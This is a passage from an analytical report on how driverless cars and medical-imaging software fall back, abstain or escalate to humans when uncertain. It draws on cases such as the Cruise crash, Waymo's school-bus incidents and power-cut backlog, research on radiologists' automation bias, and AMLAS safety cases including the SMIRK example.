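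Exponent and Koopman agree on the separate decision to move again. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's automated driving system first responded sensibly to uncertainty. It no longer had a reliable track of a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road and braked in case it was a person. However, it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without determining where the object had gone.

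CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent identified behind the pullover. The ADS failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. Pulling over, the fallback, therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed. Staying still would have been the right response even with all three errors.

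Wheel slip, a much simpler signal, limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, which triggered the degraded mode and brought the car to a gradual stop. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The slip monitor worked independently of the camera and lidar processing that had lost track of her, although it could not recognise a pedestrian.

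Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving and they were too late to prevent the pullover. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. He speculates that Cruise may have favoured a quick pullover because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. By early November Cruise had recalled 950 vehicles.

In this crash, recognition failed first, and the ADS did not detect that its interpretation of the collision was unreliable. The fallback then worsened the injury before anyone could intervene. A fallback has to work in unusual situations like this one, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical", because those are when a system is most likely to need it.

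Koopman also objects to the term "minimal risk condition", because J3016's definition doesn't guarantee the lowest available risk. The new UN regulation uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". But SAE warned in April 2026 that the draft did not require companies to report a fallback that ended in an unsafe place or caused conflicts on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under that draft, a company could count a pullover like Cruise's as a successful fallback, even if another rule required it to report the injury.

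Stopping in the lane is not always safe either. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) mentions that a malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stationary in traffic in Wuhan. Driverless cars also blocked streets during a power outage in San Francisco. Stopping is more dangerous when many cars do it at once, because they can block an ambulance's route.

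### When an ordinary reading is not available

In imaging, the usual fallback is for a doctor to read the scan without the software. PRAIM, the German mammography study, kept the usual two readers for every examination, so patients still received the standard double reading when the software abstained. The fallback is less safe if the hospital has reorganised its work around the software.

Triage software makes the scans it does not flag wait longer, because it reorders the queue without giving radiologists more time. Suppose that scans arrive at random, flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average, and radiologists are busy 90% of the time. If the average wait is 60 minutes when they read scans in order of arrival, and the software then moves 30% of scans to the front, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 8 minutes for the flagged scans and 82 minutes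 for the rest. A scan on which the software abstains would therefore wait about 22 minutes longer on average than without the software, unless the hospital treats it separately.

Staff may also assume that the software has checked a scan when it has not, as with the children's scans that Sammer described, or expect it to flag a scan that it will not flag, as in the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case. A person who would have raised the alarm without the software then waits for an alert. The abstention therefore removes a safeguard, although the radiologist will still read the scan eventually.

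There may also be too few radiologists left to read the examinations the software abstains on, because a screening service would keep fewer of them the better the software worked. In the Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues, radiologists had to read only about 62% of mammograms. If a service cut its staff to match and a scanner upgrade then made the software abstain on 90%, 28 examinations would join a backlog for every 100 women screened.

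Delays of this kind can fall on patients who are more likely to have disease. At the German diabetes centre that tested IDx-DR, disease was more common among patients without a result, so reading their cases last would have delayed care for the group that needed it more.

### What a safe default requires

A car's safe default has to rely as little as possible on the perception that is in doubt. After a collision, this usually means staying still until a person or an independent sensor confirms that nobody is under or next to the car. On a fast road, it may mean continuing to a shoulder, which requires enough working perception to get there. Developers should not let the system drive where no acceptable stopping place is within reach. At a flooded road, the car has to stop before the water, because stopping in it is no safer than driving through. The company also has to plan for many cars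 needing the same fallback at once, since one storm or software fault can affect the whole fleet.

When the software abstains on a scan, the hospital has to mark the scan clearly as "not analysed", set a time limit for a human reading and keep enough readers to handle a sudden rise in abstentions. It also has to decide where these scans go in the queue. In the triage example, suppose the software abstains on 5% of scans and the hospital moves them to the front with the flagged ones. Those 5% would wait about 9 minutes instead of 82, and the remaining scans would wait about five minutes longer.

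## Passing the decision to a person

A car that has stopped because its software is unsure still has to move again, and a scan without a software result still needs a diagnosis. Engineers use the term "escalation" for passing such a decision to a person. It works only if the person answers correctly and in time. Waymo's remote agents could not keep up with requests during a power cut in San Francisco, and one agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. In medical imaging, most of the evidence comes from experiments on how readers respond to wrong suggestions from software.

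### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, whereas remote driving means that the person steers and brakes it. Most public descriptions of remote assistance come from the companies that provide it, many in replies to questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote assistance staff of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

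Requests usually come from the vehicle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones, where the ADS may send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's cars request approval before they do something outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a request to check whether a Waymo car is clean.

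Waymo's agents wait in a pool, answer a request from a car and return to the pool. They don't have to watch a car constantly, which the operator in Tempe failed to do. But they learn of a problem only if the ADS requests help. If it classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, no agent receives a request.

An agent at Waymo can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected. When the ADS may have missed or mislabelled an object, the video is more useful than the 3D picture, because the picture will contain the same error.

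The agent can answer the car's question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps working on the problem, and Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The ADS can also delay or reject the agent's advice. In its reply to Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

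All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. This is believable when the vehicle can check the advice itself, for example by detecting a cyclist in its path, but less so when the ADS requested the advice because it could not determine the answer on its own.

Remote assistance and remote driving are slightly less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. Tesla lets its agents take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that nobody had done this outside training. Connection delays matter far more for remote driving than for assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting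 that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in that time.

### The school buses

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025 a news report described a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students getting off. The agency opened an investigation in October.

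Waymo explained the failure in December, when it filed a recall with NHTSA for 3,067 vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the ADS predicted what other road users meant to do. After stopping for a school bus, the ADS could treat the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The ADS had recognised the bus and responded correctly at first, so on Waymo's account the failure was in prediction and planning. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It finished installing the corrected software on November 17, more than three weeks before filing the recall.

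The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses, and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply in an email dated November 24, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. On December 3, NHTSA also asked, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what part remote assistance played and how the automated driving system or a remote agent decided that a car could pass a stopped bus.

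On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on an Austin street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what followed. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, the agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and there was no crash.

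The car had stopped, and the ADS had flagged its uncertainty and requested help. The agent then gave the wrong answer, and the ADS did not reject it. The NTSB's account does not explain why the agent made the error. Bad visibility is an unlikely reason, because the day was clear. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection might have shown the agent outdated images, or that the agent might not have had a US driver's licence. Neither seems likely for an agent in Michigan, where Waymo reports a typical delay of 150 milliseconds. The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

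A car can give weight to an agent's answer without treating it as certain. Suppose the ADS puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 2.3\%$$

If passing a loading bus is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the 2% threshold from the flooded-road example applies, so here the car should stay where it is. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single "No" may not be enough evidence for the car to proceed. Waiting longer or asking a second agent would do little harm.

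Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on January 14, this time a bus on a special-needs route. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the December recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. But Austin had already reached 19 when NHTSA sent its email in November 2025, so that figure leaves out the January incidents and is little help in estimating how many followed the update.

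The update may still have worked as Waymo designed it to, by stopping the ADS from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. But it could not stop an agent from giving a wrong answer, which leads to the same violation. NHTSA intends to establish what caused the later incidents, and its findings will determine whether Waymo has to correct the software, the work of its agents or both.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and the number of citations depends on how violations are recorded. Koopman points out that Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, while the reports from Atlanta relied on witnesses. He also roughly estimates that Waymo's cars committed these violations perhaps ten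 times as often as human drivers. The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a human agent a request for confirmation before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog and slow replies added to the congestion.

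Waymo eventually suspended the service. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 city hearing on the episode. Waymo's cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

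The SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo's data for nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The count of stoppages is more plausible than the count of cars, because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across all its cities two months later.

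The cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule for crossing them. The failure arose because their fallback was to wait in the road for a person to reply, and too few people were available. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That distinction is not clear-cut, since the software generated the requests for help.

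Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Level 3 may be a better classification than Level 4 for a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane until an agent replies, where a human driver would not. He suspects that the industry manages its queues of requests badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard to do if the system treats each request separately.

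Such a queue can form quickly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. If each request took 30 seconds and every car asked for help once every ten minutes, the fleet would send 300 requests a minute, but the agents could handle only 140.

The backlog would eventually level off, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. This would happen once only 1,400 cars were driving, since they would send 140 requests a minute, as many as the agents could handle. The other 1,600 cars, more than half of the fleet, would each be waiting for about 11 minutes. (It is a coincidence that San Francisco also had 1,600 stoppages.) On a day when each car asked only once an hour, the same agents would handle 50 requests a minute and be idle almost two thirds of the time.

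Enough staff for an average day may therefore be too few when one event affects many cars. Waymo told Markey that it forecasts requests by city and time of day, and that requests per mile have fallen as the ADS has improved. Neither the forecasts nor the lower rate helps much if hundreds of cars meet their first dark traffic signal within the same few minutes.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests that the cars send to agents. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and told the city that it had set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but they also mean fewer checks on the ADS. Whether the change made the cars safer depends on how often agents had been correcting bad decisions at dark signals, which Waymo has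 not published.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey's 14 questions covered how often agents intervene, where they work, how they qualify and how long messages take. His office published its findings on March 31, 2026. The findings include these one-way message times; a dash means they give no figure.

| Company | Where agents work | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | – | – |
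| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | Texas, California | – | – |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | – |
| Zoox | United States | – | 333 ms |

Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local American rules, retrains them every six months and leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the United States. It also pointed to a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by the certification company TÜV SÜD.

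The dispute over distance seems less important than either side claims. Using an agent in the Philippines adds a tenth of a second to a process that, by Waymo's account, takes seconds on average. That average is also consistent with waits of many minutes on a bad day, as happened in San Francisco. Waymo did not give figures for the slowest 1% of replies, which would have been more useful than the speed of the network.

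Every company declined to disclose how often its agents help. Markey's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo answered that the raw number is not material because the ADS resolves many requests by itself after sending them.

Waymo has a point that a car that never asks for help may be overconfident. But without the number, nobody outside the company can work out how often cars receive wrong answers. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, agents who gave 50,000 answers a day would give five wrong ones a day, while agents who gave 500 a day would give one every 20 days.

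Waymo also claimed confidentiality for its ratio of agents to cars, its internal procedures and any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. It had already published the number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet, which give a ratio of about one agent for every 43 cars, though not all of those cars are on the road at once. Waymo sent its reply five weeks after the incident in Austin, and the NTSB made the agent's "No" public two weeks later. Motional reported no crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. It also disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These figures are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

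Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard covers these working conditions. Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Learning to defer

In a hospital that uses Chow's rule, only the software's confidence determines whether a scan goes to a clinician. Learning to defer also takes into account how well the clinician is likely to do. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the clinician is right about scan $x$, and $c$ the cost of the clinician's time, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. The software should defer when

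$$h(x) - c > \max_k p_k(x)$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.02 and the software gives its top class a probability of 0.85 on each of two scans. Radiologists are right 95% of the time on scans like the first and 75% of the time on scans like the second, so the software passes on the first and keeps the second. Under Chow's rule, it would either keep both or pass both on.

Developers estimate $h$ from past cases, as Google did for CoDoC. They can also train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that training focuses the classifier on scans clinicians find hard.

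Both sides of the inequality are estimated from past cases, so they may be wrong for unfamiliar scans. After a scanner upgrade, the software's probability may be too high, so it keeps scans that it should pass on. The estimate for the clinician may also be wrong, but probably by less, because human readers in Grampian did about as well after the upgrade as before it. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could override the rule and send such scans to a person.

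### How readers respond to wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. The best-known experiment in breast imaging is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

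| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to the RSNA, a radiology society, did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm, however, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have raised the radiologists' accuracy in the middle column. A comparison with no suggestion would separate the two effects. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Nobody knows how far the result applies in clinics, where radiologists use a real product for months and have time to learn its weaknesses or to become less watchful for them.

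In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI software's findings and once without. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

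The very experienced readers in this study therefore resisted the software, although those in the mammography experiment did not. With only nine readers, the difference may be due to chance. It may also matter that the software's mistakes in this study were false alarms. A specialist can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but the software doesn't mark a finding it misses.

The readings without software also show how easy it is to exaggerate automation bias. The inexperienced readers were suspicious of these scans in 11 of 30 readings without the software and 23 with it, so the software accounts for about 12 of the 23. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so its count can include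 trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice despite such a warning. People also make the opposite error. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject the software's output. Training that only makes clinicians more suspicious of software could therefore lead them to miss some of the cancers it finds.

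These results weaken the common safety argument that radiologists who are right about 80% of the time will catch about 80% of the software's errors. In the mammography experiment, radiologists correctly rated between 20% and 46% of the wrongly labelled examinations. A radiologist who has already seen the software's answer is not an independent check on it, and this matters most when the software gives a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar scan. One remedy is to have the radiologist record an opinion before the software's answer appears. When the software abstains, it should also hide its low-confidence guess, because a radiologist who sees the guess may follow it.

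### Whether readers do better on the cases they receive

If software clears the easy scans and hands over the rest, radiologists see a different mix of cases. Suppose that six of 1,000 screened women have cancer, and the software correctly clears 600 women without it. The remaining 400 scans include all six cancers, so cancer is two and a half times as common among them. Radiologists might do better because they expect to find something and have more time for each scan. They might also do worse, because reading hard cases without easy ones in between is tiring, or because seeing so many suspicious scans leads them to call back too many women.

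The retrospective studies cannot show whether readers would do equally well on a harder selection of cases. The Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues and Google's tests of CoDoC both used readers' past decisions and assumed their performance would not change. PRAIM cannot show this either, because its radiologists still read every examination.

The assumption matters because the benefit of deferring can be small. Suppose the software reads 800 clear scans and 200 hard ones, and is right on 95% of the clear scans and 70% of the hard ones, or 900 in all. If radiologists take over the hard scans and get 85% of them right, as they did in ordinary work, the total rises to 930. But if they get only 65% right when they read nothing but hard scans, the total is 890, which is worse than letting the software read everything.

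Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, come closer to the question. They tested how breast radiologists react to a high share of cancers and to AI support, using Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. That is far higher than the share of cancers among the examinations any software would hand over in screening. The radiologists also read the mammograms first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later, so a change between the two rounds could partly reflect practice. A more direct test would take the examinations on which a particular product abstains and compare radiologists' accuracy when they read only those with their accuracy when the same examinations are mixed into a normal day's work.

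### Remote agents and radiologists compared

A remote agent usually has seconds to reply, because a stopped car may be blocking a road. A radiologist can normally take minutes, and a screening mammogram can wait for days, so a hospital can more easily get a second opinion on a doubtful scan. A remote assistance centre could also get a second opinion on the few questions where a wrong answer could injure someone and a delay would do little harm, such as those about school buses.

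Radiologists also tend to have more information. They can often look at earlier scans, read the patient's history and order another test. An agent has video and a 3D picture of a street that may be in an unfamiliar city, and a question framed by the ADS. If the question is too narrow, the agent may answer it and overlook something more important. A question such as the one in Austin does give agents one advantage over readers who see a suggested diagnosis, because it does not suggest an answer. But when agents only have to approve a plan, they can see what the software has proposed, so automation bias may well affect them too. None of the companies' replies to Markey includes a measurement of this bias.

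Both groups face sudden surges in work. A power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and a scanner upgrade can make software abstain on most of a hospital's scans. The hospital has more time to react, because its backlog builds up over days. But it cannot quickly train more radiologists, while a robotaxi company can take cars off the road.

Responsibility is clearest in the hospital, where a named radiologist signs the report, though this can be unfair if the radiologist takes the blame for an error that the software encouraged. Waymo says that the ADS in its driverless cars is always in control, but the ADS in Austin acted on a person's answer. Waymo told Markey that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and requires them to retrain before they return to live work. That may improve the agent, but the wording of the question stays the same and the car can still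 act on a single "No". Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, whereas state regulators had imposed no visible penalty on Waymo. He suggests a points system for automated vehicles, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in the conditions where they occur.

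## Making the case for safety before release

Most of the failures described so far became known only after a system was on the road, or after researchers had run it on thousands of real scans. Before release, a developer has to persuade a regulator, an assessor or its own managers that such failures will be rare or mild enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of the term: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

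### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops before flooded lanes". The evidence might be a record of 200 test stops. The argument is the reason to think the evidence supports the claim. In this case, it is that the test floods were similar in depth, light and approach speed to the ones the car will meet. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a full safety case looks like a tree with test results and inspection reports at its tips. A critic can accept every test result and still reject the case because the argument is weak.

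AMLAS, which engineers at the University of York developed, is a method for building the part of the tree that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers work out which dangers the component could contribute to, taking into account any person who might catch its errors and that person's automation bias.
2. Requirements: they turn those dangers into measurable targets. For example, the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than it needs to be.
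3. Data: they specify and check the images for training and testing.
4. Learning: they train the model, record their choices and test it internally.
5. Verification: they test the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Deployment: they test it inside the whole system, predict the errors it will still make and design a response to them.

The deployment stage covers unfamiliar inputs, requiring developers to monitor whether the assumptions behind the model still hold in use and show that the system responds acceptably when they don't. In one of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector is meant for daylight, so the car measures the light and returns control to the driver at dusk. In another, the system keeps track of a pedestrian whom the detector briefly loses, because people don't suddenly disappear. Uber's software in Tempe instead discarded the woman's earlier positions.

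A safety case can also depend on an unstated assumption, such as that a detector's errors are independent. Suppose the detector is right on 80% of images and decides by majority over five consecutive ones. If its errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But errors tend to repeat in consecutive video frames, and if each error persists through all five, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A safety case that used the 94% figure would need evidence that the errors are independent.

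Hawkins and colleagues note that a cancer classifier may perform differently on different X-ray machines or configurations, so the developer must define which ones are allowed. A safety case for Mia might have named the allowed software versions of the mammography machines. It would then not have covered version 1.8 from the day of the upgrade, even if no one had noticed a change in the scores.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Uber's software assigned no goals to pedestrians outside crosswalks. Even a flawless safety case for its classifier would not have corrected that omission.

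### A worked example: SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built for the purpose, and published the code, data and complete safety case. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians but does not steer, and runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

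SMIRK uses radar to measure how soon the car would reach an object. If the time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares that part of the image with the training images, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks, and then at full power.

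The team considered two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, though the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. The OOD detector is meant to prevent this needless braking, so when SMIRK encounters an unfamiliar object, it does nothing and leaves the driver in charge. SMIRK has no driver interface, so the driver gets no signal that it has rejected an object.

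The detector is an autoencoder, which flags an image it cannot rebuild accurately. At first the team gave it the whole camera image. This showed promise for noticing nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed small objects, so they switched to the area around the suspected pedestrian. The detector was still unreliable at close range, so the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently.

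The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes to serve as unfamiliar objects. The team developed the models with three adults and a cylinder. It kept a businesswoman, a boy, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, which engineers from a different company ran on 208,884 images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian model alone | With OOD detector |
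|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The OOD detector rejected all the cubes and pyramids and cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About half of the 330 false detections were pyramids. The rest were children the model had found but boxed inaccurately, so braking for them would have been right. SMIRK therefore missed pedestrians in roughly 17 more images for each pyramid it rejected.

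Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The training images included no construction workers, so it was partly reasonable for the detector to treat him as unfamiliar. But SMIRK's operational design domain includes road workers, and ignoring one is the wrong response. Uber's software had a similar flaw in how it treated objects labelled "other".

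Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows the model to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the team's results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK exceeds the written limit with the OOD detector and makes too many false detections without it. Readers can find this mismatch only because the team published everything, which companies that build real cars rarely do.

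The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, and one impact was at almost full speed. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations SMIRK could meet, braking in all of them would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

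The team acknowledges other gaps. SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road, and it does worse on partly hidden pedestrians. All human figures share one radar signature. Apart from the clouds, the simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the model was exposed to very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. The team stresses that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

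### What the driving standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as in Tempe, where the sensors worked. Developers list the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system in these known scenarios, and change it if the remaining risk is too high. They then search for unknown scenarios and add each one they find to the known list. They must also estimate how likely the system is to encounter those they have not found. For Waymo, a pickup towed backwards at an angle was presumably an unknown scenario until December 2023. The standard requires that the remaining risk be reasonable but lets the developer choose how to achieve this, which might mean retraining the classifier, adding an OOD detector or keeping the car off certain roads.

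ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It covers safety requirements for the model, the data sets, and the argument that the result is safe enough. UL 4600, written principally by Koopman and published by the American safety organisation UL, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists topics the case has to address, but sets no pass mark for road performance. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

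### Driving law at the end of 2026

The UN regulation on automated driving systems makes the safety case part of vehicle approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes drafts that require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, has a safe fallback and can handle reasonably foreseeable conditions. An authority reviews their claims, arguments and evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on this review, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Much therefore depends on whether reviewers notice problems like SMIRK's 1% limit becoming 3%.

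The regulation is not yet in force because countries can still object to it. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*). Guidance on interpreting it was still a draft over the summer, with a revision due in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

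The regulation will bind countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The United States is party only to a 1998 agreement, which produces a parallel text that each country may choose to adopt. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on that text in January. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in July the agency also began to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and that it will accept comments until July 2027. The US thus has no binding federal requirement for a safety case, although most of the driverless cars discussed in this report operate there.

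The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules cover the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios for testing and the credibility of virtual tests. In China, a mandatory standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, preferably ending at the roadside, if the driver fails to take over, and it sets a similar requirement for Level 4 cars.

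Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its safety benchmark. For journeys with no responsible person in the car, it provides for licensed operators who must detect and respond to problems. The Act leaves the details to later regulations, and the government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

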